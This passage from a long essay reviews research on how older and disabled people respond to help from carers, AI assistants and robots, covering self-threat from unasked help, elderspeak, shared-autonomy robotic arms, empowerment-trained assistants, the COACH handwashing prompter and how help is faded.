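| PowerPoint assistant, offers | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant, acts unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations when the helper was Taylor, a colleague, but only 0.24 when it was ChatGPT, because asking ChatGPT for help was about half a standard deviation more threatening than asking Taylor. When the help was unrequested, the threat people felt did not differ significantly between the two helpers.

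In the second experiment, offering help raised self-threat by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with helping on request, and acting unasked raised it by about 0.29. The difference between offering and acting could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for designers who assume that adding "Would you like me to proceed?" keeps help from feeling threatening. The question still lets a person say no before anything happens, but even mild pressure may feel threatening.

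None of these effects is dramatic. Average self-threat ratings were all below 3 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so people tended to disagree that the helper threatened them, even when it interrupted uninvited. Average willingness to accept the help was always above neutral. Harari and Amir found that people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, and they treat the threat as a reason for the reluctance. But participants rated their threat and willingness after the same short story, so a general dislike of the assistant could have affected both ratings.

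The results may not carry over to care. A presentation is a public test of competence, and one of the five self-threat statements concerns losing status for using the helper's ideas. An accountant may fear that relying on ChatGPT makes her look replaceable, but someone who needs reminding to drink water is unlikely to have that fear. But most adults regard drinking and dressing as more basic than making slides, so needing help with them could hurt far more. The participants were also about 40 on average and imagined a single message, whereas Arthur hears more than 700 tablet reminders a year. He might stop noticing them, or each one might annoy him more than the last.

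Harari and Amir think people find asking a colleague for help less threatening than asking a machine because they can return the favour. A man whose daughter washes him can't do the same for her. If the chance to reciprocate is what protects people's pride, then in his case the human helper's advantage over a machine could shrink or even reverse.

For *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, Łukasik, Tobis and colleagues (2018) showed 252 people in five European countries a photograph of a home robot. Among those aged 65 and over, 67.5% agreed that the robot should remind older people to eat or drink, compared with 89.2% of younger people. The researchers suggest that a reminder can sound like an order, and that admitting the need for one can feel like defeat.

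They may be right, but the older group accepted reminders almost as often as they accepted a robot that monitored what they ate and drank (69.8%), so reminders did not stand out as especially insulting. The younger group's strong liking for reminders was more unusual. Łukasik and colleagues point out that the younger people were thinking of a robot for somebody else, as a daughter does when she chooses the settings on her father's assistant.

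Harari and Amir propose letting people decide in advance how much initiative an assistant may take with each task, which could bring unasked help closer to requested help. If Arthur sets the six o'clock reminder himself, it isn't a sign that anyone else has noticed his memory going. The experiments did not test whether a reminder set in the morning still feels requested by the evening. Harari and Amir also cite a study by Diebel and colleagues in which unasked AI help lowered people's confidence in their competence, particularly when the AI displayed a lot of knowledge. A tablet reminder that comes with a short lecture on heart drugs may therefore do more harm than a plain one.

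### Help that people do not notice

If help hurts partly because people notice it, a helper might do better by being inconspicuous. In *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had couples keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The examinee recorded the support they had received, and their partner recorded the support they had given. Partners often reported support that the examinees did not, and this unnoticed support helped examinees cope best. *Social Support in Context of Bar Exam Preparation* (2009) describes the other half of the finding, that stressed people who recognised their partner's emotional support tended to be more anxious and depressed.

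The usual explanation is that noticing support can make people feel worse, for example by making them feel indebted or inadequate. But partners are likely to offer obvious comfort on days when someone is visibly distressed, and an examinee who is coping well may not notice that somebody else cooked dinner. Daily diaries reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

Findings from other research on couples are less simple. *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a diary study of 67 couples, reports that noticed and unnoticed support both helped when they met the person's needs. According to *When visibility matters* (2013), obvious emotional support made a discussion go better for people who were very distressed and worse for people who were not. Unnoticed support had no effect on the discussion, but people who received more of it later achieved more of their goals. *Does support need to be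 seen?* (2018), which draws on diaries from 322 married couples, reports that obvious support can make people happier with their relationship while worsening their mood.

An assistant that was always discreet would therefore fail someone who is frightened and wants to know that help is there. The case for discretion is stronger for routine matters. The review *Visible and Invisible Social Support* describes unnoticed support as indirect help that the recipient doesn't interpret as help. A robot could leave the pill box beside the kettle before Arthur makes his tea, or switch on the hall light when he gets up at night, without mentioning it.

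This is hard to reconcile with honesty. The law graduates' partners did not have to hide anything, because people who live together do many small things without comment. A machine that a company has designed to influence Arthur without his noticing is much closer to manipulation. If it moved the pill box and then congratulated him on remembering, it would be deceiving him about his own memory, and he might conclude that he no longer needs help. He also can't endorse relying on help that he doesn't know about.

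A reasonable compromise is for Arthur to know what kinds of help the assistant gives without hearing about each instance. He could agree in January that it may light the hall and move the pill box. It would then do so silently, answer truthfully whenever he asked, and keep a list he could look at. It is uncertain whether he would still benefit, because the examinees did not know that a particular act was support. Arthur would find the pill box by the kettle and could guess that the assistant had moved it, though he may still prefer this to hearing it speak.

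### Babyish speech and resistance to care

People with dementia may be unable to explain what they dislike about help, but their behaviour gives some evidence of it. Much of this evidence concerns elderspeak, the babyish way that many people talk to the old. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) gives an example from a carer helping someone dress: "Okay sweetheart, we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" The carer uses a pet name and a "we" that means "you", and elderspeak is usually spoken in a high, singsong voice. *Developing and Testing Remote Implementation for the Changing Talk Online* (Coleman, Hein and colleagues, 2022) reports that in several studies of nursing homes, elderspeak made up between 35% and 58% of staff's interactions with residents, on average.

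Kristine Williams, a nursing researcher at the University of Kansas, led a study in which researchers filmed 20 nursing-home residents while staff bathed them, dressed them and cleaned their teeth. University of Kansas Medical Center's *Baby Talk is NOT for Older Adults* explains that the researchers went through the recordings frame by frame, noting how staff spoke and whether residents turned away, screamed or said no. HealthDay's *Don't Treat Alzheimer's Patients Like Children* reports that the probability that a resident resisted was 0.55 when staff used baby talk, 0.36 when they were silent and 0.26 when they spoke normally. Williams thinks residents were expressing a need they could not put into words. Staff may also slip into baby talk to soothe someone who is already upset.

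Her later trial, *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017), provides stronger evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to a training group or a control group, and filmed 29 staff with 27 residents who had dementia. Babyish speech fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points from 34.6%, and resistance fell by an average of 15.3 points from 35.7%. Most of the improvement remained three months later. The training predicted the change in speech, and each 10-point drop in babyish speech went with a drop of about 4 points in resistance. The link between speech and resistance is only a correlation, and staff may find it easier to speak normally to someone who is having a calm week. Tundra Space's *Changing Talk Online Training (CHATO)* lists a much larger trial of an online version, with 5,043 participants and a completion date of May 2026.

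Hospital patients behave similarly. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 care encounters between 16 patients and 53 nursing staff, and patients rejected care in almost half of them. The odds of rejection were 62% lower when the share of babyish speech from staff was 15 percentage points lower, and 63% lower when the patient's pain was one point lower. An assistant that put every refusal down to wounded pride would miss patients who refuse because they are in pain.

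A machine can avoid pet names and phrases like "our pill" more reliably than a tired aide can, because a developer only has to remove them once. But developers could introduce the problem by asking a voice system to sound warm and simple for older users. García argues that speech can be simple without being condescending. Shorter sentences and repetition can help people understand, while an exaggerated tone tends to make the same words patronising. Someone with early dementia may hear a singsong voice as an insult, though the same voice might help hold the attention of someone with severe dementia. For most users, an assistant should probably use short sentences in an ordinary adult voice.

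Residents resisted more when staff handled them without speaking than when staff talked to them normally. A robot that washed or lifted people in silence, on the theory that help hurts least when it goes unnoticed, could therefore upset them. People notice being touched, and it is probably less alarming when they know what is about to happen.

### Whether a machine spares people shame

Human help can hurt in ways that self-threat doesn't cover. A person may feel ashamed because somebody sees her undressed, or feel like a burden because her daughter gave up an afternoon. In principle a machine could relieve both feelings, since it doesn't judge her body or give up free time to help her. Harari and Amir found that people felt more threatened asking ChatGPT for help than asking Taylor, but this doesn't rule out such relief, because none of their self-threat statements covers feeling like a nuisance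 or being embarrassed at being seen.

A blind man who needs to read a letter from a clinic may be relieved to use an app that describes images from his phone's camera, because a neighbour who read it to him would learn his diagnosis. He can also have the app read the letter again at midnight without apologising. This may be one reason so many people with visual impairments want AI assistants, though people can want them just for convenience. If the app misreads a dosage, the man may still have to ask his neighbour.

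The Brazilian man who controlled his television with his eyes was glad to ask for help less often, seemingly because he felt like less of a burden. But he still needed a caregiver to set up the computer, so he had exchanged many small requests for one larger one. His case also suggests that a machine hurts less when it feels like a tool. A man who changes the channel by looking at a button is still doing it himself. The proud men in the study by Nagurney and colleagues might accept that, but hate getting spoken instructions from a device, such as to drink some water.

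Evidence on intimate care is mixed. The older Koreans who most wanted a robot's help in the bathroom were also uneasy about its touch. Their answers don't show how many of them would also dislike an aide's touch, and someone who can't wash alone has to compare the two. The care workers who judged videos of four robots, none of whom were receiving the care themselves, disagreed about whether a machine spares patients embarrassment.

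Whether a machine spares people shame probably also depends on who receives the information it collects. A bathroom camera that sends pictures to a call centre lets a stranger see into the room. Software that reports every accident to a daughter leaves the person as exposed as before, and perhaps more so, since an aide might have kept quiet.

A machine that seems human might bring back some of the embarrassment. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on a study of 140 people in Singapore, aged 60 to 89, who talked to a chatbot with the cartoon face of a warm-hearted local woman. Those who found it more human-like were less inclined to use such a chatbot in daily life. Those who found its replies genuine, or felt that talking to it was like talking to a friend, were more inclined to. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study doesn't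 show that older adults prefer a less human version, as the headline suggests. The chatbot was also a companion, and people may want different things from a machine that helps them use the toilet. Still, the study gives developers little reason to make an assistant pass for a person, and doing so would be dishonest.

### A study that could settle it

A trial could separate these explanations by keeping the help the same and varying only who gives it and who starts it. The participants would be people who need reminders and other small services at home. They should include some who have already refused or returned a device, since people who volunteer to try a robot probably mind help least. Participants would hear the same short sentences through a kitchen speaker, spoken by a human carer in some weeks and by software in others, and they would always know which. The carer and the software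 would each wait for a request in half of their weeks and speak first in the other half.

Several times a week, participants would rate how much the latest help had made them feel incompetent, ashamed or like a burden. They would also report their pain and mood from before the help arrived, because people who feel worse get more help. If ratings of requested and unasked machine help differ by 0.24 standard deviations, as they did for ChatGPT, a study comparing separate groups would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each participant tried both kinds and the two ratings correlated at 0.5, about 140 people in total would be enough.

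Few robots can wash people yet, so the part of the trial on intimate care would have to start with something simpler, such as comparing a fall sensor in the bathroom with an aide waiting outside the door. Testing whether distress leads to depression would take at least a year, with some people randomly assigned to the least distressing kind of help throughout.

If people felt less ashamed with the software than with the carer when both used the same words, that would be a good reason to give machines the tasks people find most embarrassing. If unasked help hurt equally whoever gave it, replacing the carer would achieve little, and designers would do better to work on how an assistant waits to be asked. If hardly anyone minded either helper when the words were plain and adult, much of the distress that Newsom and Schulz recorded in 1998 may have come from the way people helped.

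## How much control people want when a machine acts for them

A speaker that reminds Arthur about his tablets leaves him to pick them up and swallow them. A robotic arm that lifts food to someone's mouth carries out the action itself, so it matters how much of the movement the person controls. Most of the research concerns people steering such an arm with a joystick, which is slow. The arm can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a simple joystick controls only two of these at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. Engineers would like the robot to take over some of the steering. They call it shared autonomy when the user's commands and the robot's plan both control the robot.

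### Blending two commands

The most common method is to average the two. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use this rule:

executed command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The number α is the robot's share. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the robot decides the direction.

Suppose a woman wants a cup that is ahead of the robot's hand and to its left. She pushes the joystick straight forward, which tells the hand to move forward at 10 centimetres a second. Under the robot's plan, the hand would move directly toward the cup, at 6 centimetres a second forward and 8 to the left.

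| α | Forward (cm/s) | Left (cm/s) | Angle away from her command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 13° |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 27° |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 41° |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 53° |

When a robotic arm gives its user more help, it takes a better path but departs further from the user's commands. Collier and colleagues found that people tended to feel less in control when the angle between their command and the arm's movement was larger, and suggest that a robot could monitor this angle during a task.

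Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase while the robot steers right, an equal blend takes the arm into the vase. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection and also points out that a blending system usually has to guess what the user wants before it can help. Many systems increase α only as they become more confident in the guess, and on a crowded table that may not happen until the hand has almost reached the object.

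### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues built a planner that starts helping before the person's goal is certain. It gives each possible goal a probability, estimates how much work would remain to reach each goal after each possible movement, and chooses the movement that leaves the least work on average, weighted by those probabilities.

For example, a robot might be helping a man pick up one of three bites of food with a fork that points sideways. Turning the fork down saves ten seconds whichever bite he wants. Moving it right saves four seconds if he wants the right-hand bite and wastes four if he doesn't. While the robot estimates a 50% chance that he wants that bite, moving right saves nothing on average (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0), so it only turns the fork down. Once he nudges the joystick to the right and the estimate rises to 90%, moving right saves 3.2 seconds on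 average, so the robot does that too.

The planner updates its probabilities only from the joystick. If it also counted the arm's motion as evidence, the arm could drift towards one bite and that motion could keep raising the probability that he wanted it. The planner assumes that he won't change his mind halfway.

In the first test, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the planner than with blending and moved the joystick less, but they felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though with so few people that could be chance. One was a little faster with the planner but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". People who liked the planner let the arm move mostly on its own and corrected it now and then, whereas those who preferred blending often pushed against it.

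The second test, with 23 able-bodied adults, was harder. They had to position a fork above one of three bites of food. Besides blending and the planner, they tried steering alone and a fully automatic mode. Each increase in automation made them feel less in control, yet this time they preferred the planner to blending. Blending helped for only 31% of the time, and its help took 29 seconds on average to start. By then they had already turned the fork to face down, which was the most awkward part. Javdani and colleagues concluded that the timing of the help had mattered more than the amount.

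The automatic mode was the fastest and took the least effort, but on average people ranked it below steering alone. This difference too could be chance. The robot also chose the bite in this mode, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Another said that it "made me feel inadequate". A robot that asked which bite to pick up would solve the first participant's problem but wouldn't help the second, who seems to have minded not doing the task.

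### What people chose in other experiments

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, compared two groups of people with spinal cord injuries over three weeks. One group steered a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm manually, while the other supervised the same arm as it worked automatically. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had people adjust the robot's assistance themselves until it suited them. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, took a robotic arm to a rehabilitation and care trade fair in Düsseldorf. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, whose feeding robot was later placed in someone's home for a month, published a 2020 study on whether more autonomy is always better.

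| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 people with spinal cord injury | Picking up and placing everyday objects | Manual group more satisfied, though automation took less effort |
| Gopinath and colleagues | 17 people, 4 with spinal cord injury | Customising the help from a robotic arm | Everyone settled on a level of help |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, as summarised by Collier and colleagues | People with mobility impairments | Eating with a feeding robot | Tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control |
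| Goldau and colleagues | 24 wheelchair users | Moving objects from a shelf to a basket | Preferred automation peaked at 5 out of 10, and nobody chose the highest levels |
| Collier and colleagues | 24 people, mostly aged 30 or under | Grasping objects with a dial to set α | Sense of agency fell as α rose, and most people kept α near 0.5 |

The results mostly agree, but each is weaker than a summary table would suggest. Kim and colleagues split only ten people between two modes, so one or two keen joystick users could have raised the manual group's average. Javdani and colleagues note that the two modes took about the same time in that study. Automation saved effort but not time, which gave people less reason to give up control.

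Collier and colleagues report that participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study chose settings that did not give the best performance, even after trying the one that did. This makes their preference harder to dismiss. An engineer who set the help for maximum speed would have given them a setting they had already turned down.

At the trade fair, people rejected the highest levels of automation because they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, though they agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. But they had just spent up to an hour with a system in the middle of the scale, which showed likely movements as arrows on smart glasses and let the user choose whether to follow them. They had not tried a fully automatic version that day, so a rating of 5 could mean they liked what they had used, or were unsure and picked the middle. Their complaints are more informative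 than their ratings. People often couldn't tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow. Some also wanted to steer manually, and they wanted to see which object the robot was aiming for.

Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. After grasping a can at a preset α, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Most could notice a change in α of 0.2 but not of 0.1. Ratings of agency fell as α rose, and people who felt more in control tended to move the arm along a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). But some people with a lot of help followed a nearly ideal path and still felt in control.

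The participants then set α themselves while picking up a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 54% of the 192 attempts, the average α was at or close to 0.5. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of attempts nobody touched it once the arm was moving, so this is limited evidence of what they preferred. When people moved away from the middle, they more often chose more help. They used nearly full help in about 20% of attempts and none in under 5%.

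Full help was milder in this study, so the result may not contradict the wheelchair users. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, at a speed the person set, and the robot already knew which object to pick up. People may have been happy to hand over the steering because they still controlled when the arm moved and how fast. Collier and colleagues warn that disabled people may experience agency differently, so a study of young, mostly student-aged volunteers can't show what a wheelchair user would choose.

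### When people want the machine to do more

Task difficulty seems to be the best predictor of how much control people want. People were lukewarm about the planner for picking up a cup but found it more attractive when they had to line up a fork. Collier and colleagues describe earlier work in which how forceful people wanted the help to be depended on how complex the task seemed to them and how accurately the robot predicted what they wanted. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* reports that partly automatic control was significantly faster than manual control for fiddly tasks such as turning a knob or grasping a bottle. People may still prefer manual control, but the slower it is, the more time they lose by insisting on it.

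Fatigue probably matters too. Controlling the arm with head movements made two of the people at the trade fair tense, and someone who enjoys steering the arm at breakfast may be too tired to do it by supper. An hour-long experiment can't show this. Company may have a similar effect, because it is hard to follow a conversation while guiding a fork with a joystick. A man might steer when he eats alone and want the robot to take over when his daughter visits, or he might be embarrassed to have her watch a machine feed him.

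*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose user clicks one button to scoop food, another to wipe the spoon and a third to bring it to the mouth. The robot carries out each step by itself, so the user decides when each mouthful comes without having to steer the robot. Most of the testing took place in a laboratory, where people with motor impairments generally found the robot comfortable and easy to use. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak, also fed himself with it at home, but he had helped to develop the system and so was not a typical user. The good ratings show that people accepted this arrangement, but not that they preferred it to the alternatives.

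Only longer use at home can show whether these preferences last, and Goldau and colleagues call for such tests. A month with a feeding robot is long enough for someone to tire of clicking "scoop", or to stop trusting a robot that keeps missing the food. Until there are more results, the safest design probably lets people choose a level of help for each task before they start and change it when they like. A dial that needs attention during the task is less useful. Collier and colleagues' participants made a change big enough to notice in only 16% of attempts, perhaps because they were busy steering.

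### Training an assistant to widen a person's options

Both blending and the planner need a list of things the person might want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried to do without one in *AvE*. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could clear a path and let her go wherever she likes. They trained assistants to help in the second way by rewarding them for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions determine what happens next.

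Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting state, or how much one could learn about the outcome by knowing what she did. If every action has a definite result, it equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair can get from her hall to two rooms. Her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a robot opens the doors to the bathroom and the garden, she can reach four places and has 2 bits. Opening a cupboard too narrow for her chair adds nothing. Carrying her to the garden whatever she does also adds nothing, because where she ends up then doesn't depend on her actions.

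Du and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person boxed in by four blocks. An assistant that guessed the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded if the real goal was one of them. If it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55%, often because the assistant had put a block on the spot the person wanted to reach. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.6 for an assistant that guessed correctly. Guessing is therefore better when there are only a few known goals, such as three bites on a plate.

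Twenty people then played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft with help from software that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the software's training included a reward for empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. Empowerment took too long to calculate, so the reward used a rough estimate based on how widely the craft's position varied over ten simulated futures. The software learned to steady the craft, which made it easier for people to steer.

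*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the method work in more complicated settings, including a cooking game. It measured the influence people have when they behave as they normally do, rather than the most they could have. In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The partners were simulated, so the experiment could not show whether people would find this helpful or irritating.

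Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. They trained it to supply text that is easy to predict and to stop where the writer has a real choice. For each training example, they kept the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. A similar assistant, with a threshold of 50%, could help a woman write to her doctor. If "I am writing to" has a probability of 90%, the assistant can fill it in. If the most likely next word, "cancel", has a probability of 40%, the whole phrase has a probability of 36%, so the assistant stops and she writes the next word herself.

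In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a standard one 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. A kitchen robot could follow the same principle by filling the kettle, getting out a cup and then waiting for its owner to choose tea or coffee.

### Where that aim goes wrong

People don't always want more options. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the software kept the spacecraft hovering and could prevent the player from landing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to talk them out of having the child. Similarly, if Arthur tells his assistant in the morning to insist on an afternoon walk, an assistant trained only to keep his options open would have a reason to ignore him.

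Predictable actions can also matter to the person who does them. If a man buttons his shirt the same way every morning, an assistant trained like the coding one might predict this and do it for him, leaving him free to decide what to do with his day. A programmer is usually glad to skip routine work, but this man may want to keep buttoning his own shirt. If he always has tea, the assistant might also stop asking what he wants to drink, although he likes being asked.

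Helping one person can also leave someone else with less control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a small grid with walls and boxes. They counted how often the assistant left the bystander with less influence than an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27–56% of layouts when they trained the assistant to increase its user's empowerment, and in 49–96% when they trained it to guess and serve the user's goal. Some assistants stopped on the spot the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns and did so whenever the bystander moved near the user.

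Many people who need care live with someone else who needs space and help. Brian Marquis, whose robot prompts him, lives with his wife, who uses a wheelchair. If the robot waited in the hallway, ready for him, he could walk round it but she might be stuck. A grid of 25 squares is a poor model of a home, and a random assistant is an odd standard of comparison because it may free a trapped bystander by luck. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for both people's empowerment. In about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost influence, the bystander now gained some, and in the rest there was no significant change. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers found no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

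## How to withdraw help without harm

Help from a care assistant will eventually change or stop. The user may recover or send the assistant away, or its maker may run out of money. Stopping can hurt people even when the help was good for them. The best-known example comes from a retirement home in the 1970s, where students visited residents and then stopped.

### The students who stopped visiting

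In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz described an experiment in which he randomly assigned about 40 residents to four groups. One group decided how often a student visited and for how long. A second group had no say but knew the times in advance. Students dropped in on the third group unannounced, and the fourth group had no visits. Schulz kept the amount and quality of the visits the same for the first three groups, so any difference between them would have to come from control or predictability, not from company alone.

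Residents who could control or predict the visits did better, physically and psychologically, than the other two groups. Choosing the times had no clear advantage over just knowing them. The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later, and reported in 1978 that those who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed stable.

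Schiamberg (1985), in *The Ecology of Older Adult Locus of Control, Mindlessness, and Self-Esteem*, contrasts this with Langer and Rodin's experiment, in which the residents with plants still seemed better off after 18 months. One possible explanation draws on a 1978 theory by Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, according to which a new sense of control should last if people attribute it to something in themselves that is permanent and affects much of their lives. Langer and Rodin's residents had been told that they were responsible for themselves, which they could go on believing. Schulz's residents could control or predict only the timing of a student's visits, which then stopped. A related explanation is that the talk about responsibility made residents feel competent, whereas the visits did not.

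The two experiments may differ mainly for a simpler reason. Langer and Rodin's residents kept their plants, while the help in the other experiment stopped.

The residents who had unannounced visits also lost their visitors but did not decline, so missing the students' company can't fully explain the decline in the others. But each group had only about ten people, and they were old, so two or three serious illnesses could have produced much of the decline. People whose health had improved also had more room to decline, and returning to their original condition would be less worrying than ending up below it. Schulz himself thought the extra attention might have confused the results.

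The study is too small to show that withdrawing help usually harms people, but it gives designers a reason to ask what remains when an assistant is gone. If Arthur has learned to check his own pill box, he can still do so without the speaker, but he has nothing to replace the speaker's talk at six if knowing it would come was the best part of his day.

### Fading prompts

Fading means reducing help step by step as the person manages more. Teachers and therapists often do this by ranking their prompts. Suppose a man is relearning how to make tea. A helper working from least to most help would first wait, then ask "What comes next?", then tell him to put the teabag in the cup, then point to it, and put it in for him only if all that failed. This help fades by itself, because once the man acts on the question, the helper never reaches the later steps. A helper working from most to least would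 start by guiding his hand and do a little less each day. The man would make fewer mistakes but get more help than he needed, which makes sense if the kettle could scald him.

Occupational therapists call the first method graded cueing. In 2014 Jillian Greczek and colleagues had a small humanoid robot use it in a copying game with 12 children with autism. The robot gave vague hints first, then more specific ones if a child still had the pose wrong. This small study of children playing a game shows that a robot can follow the method, but it offers little evidence about adults at home.

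COACH applied a similar idea to washing hands. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, describe a camera above a sink that follows a person's hands and towel, and a computer that works out which of five steps they have reached. COACH can then do one of five things:

- keep watching
- give a general spoken prompt, such as "Can you turn the water on?"
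- give a more specific one, such as "Try turning the silver knobs"
- add a video of the step
- call the caregiver

COACH's observations can be ambiguous. A woman who touches the tap may have turned it on or just rested her hand there. The system therefore continually estimates how likely each possibility is, and how aware and responsive she is. It chooses its action with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for making decisions when important facts are hidden.

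A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how COACH chooses between prompting and waiting. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for annoying the user with an unnecessary prompt and 3 points for leaving her stuck. If there is a 20% chance that she is stuck, the average penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for waiting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for prompting, so COACH should wait. If the chance rises to 30%, the average penalty is 0.9 for waiting and 0.7 for prompting, so it should prompt. A designer who wants COACH to wait longer can raise the penalty for unnecessary prompts.

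### The COACH trial

Six people with dementia washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks at a care facility in Toronto. They spent about two weeks without the assistant, COACH, two with it, two without it and two with it again. The study is one of the few that took an assistant away and measured what happened. The table gives the average number of steps, out of five, that each person completed without human help.

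| Person | Without | With COACH | Without again | With COACH again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 92 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 73 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps on their own with COACH, and the caregiver had to step in about 60% less often. Mihailidis and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the device and had not learned the task, because their performance dropped when they no longer had it. But the 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man still did better than they had before using it. Perhaps they had learned a little, or had got used to the room.

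The caregiver's behaviour also changed. Without COACH, she stayed and prompted people whenever she thought they needed it. With COACH, she waited in the hallway unless the system called her or she saw a problem. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from her letting people wash without her help, as Baltes might have predicted. Over about 120 washes, COACH gave 299 prompts, of which 152 were mistaken, and people completed only 30 steps in response to a prompt. A fairer test would include a period with the caregiver in the hallway and COACH switched off.

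COACH's mistakes annoyed people. More than a third of all prompts wrongly told someone to use the soap, often while they were drying their hands. The 87-year-old, who hardly needed help, would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to shut up. When COACH failed to notice that someone was stuck, they were less frustrated than by a wrong prompt, but they usually couldn't finish alone. The 89-year-old kept skipping the soap and ignored COACH's reminders, though she used it when a human asked.

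Fading the prompts would have been wrong for the woman with severe dementia. In her first two weeks with COACH, five of its 33 correct prompts led her to complete a step. In the next two weeks, none of 40 did. She was getting worse and needed a person beside her more often. A system that prompted her less when she was silent would have left her at the sink without help.

### Assist-as-needed control

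Engineers who build robots to exercise people's arms and legs after a stroke or spinal injury have turned fading into an equation. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, give a rule for adjusting help after each movement:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The error is how far the patient missed the target, and g determines how strongly the robot responds to it. The forgetting factor f is the share of the current help that carries over to the next attempt. If the patient makes no errors, help changes as follows.

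| Attempts without an error | f = 1 | f = 0.9 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 1% |

When f = 1, the robot never reduces its help. It lifts the patient's arm well enough to prevent errors, and without errors, the level of help stays the same. The patient can therefore let the robot do the work even after he has recovered enough to do it himself.

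Patients do put in less effort when a robot helps them. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report that people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiff robot than with therapists supporting them by hand. In another study, stroke patients let an adaptive robot do most of the lifting. When engineers added a forgetting factor to reduce the robot's help, the patients worked harder and their movements became only slightly less accurate.

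The rule also restores help when a person needs it again. Suppose a man needs 100 units of help to reach a shelf, his error is any shortfall in the robot's help, and f = 0.9 and g = 0.4. Help settles at 80 units, because 0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 80. If he improves and needs only 50, he makes no errors at first, so help shrinks by a tenth each time and drops below 50 on the fifth attempt. It then settles at 40. If he gets worse again, his errors push it back up. The rule always leaves him slightly short of the help he needs, which keeps him trying.

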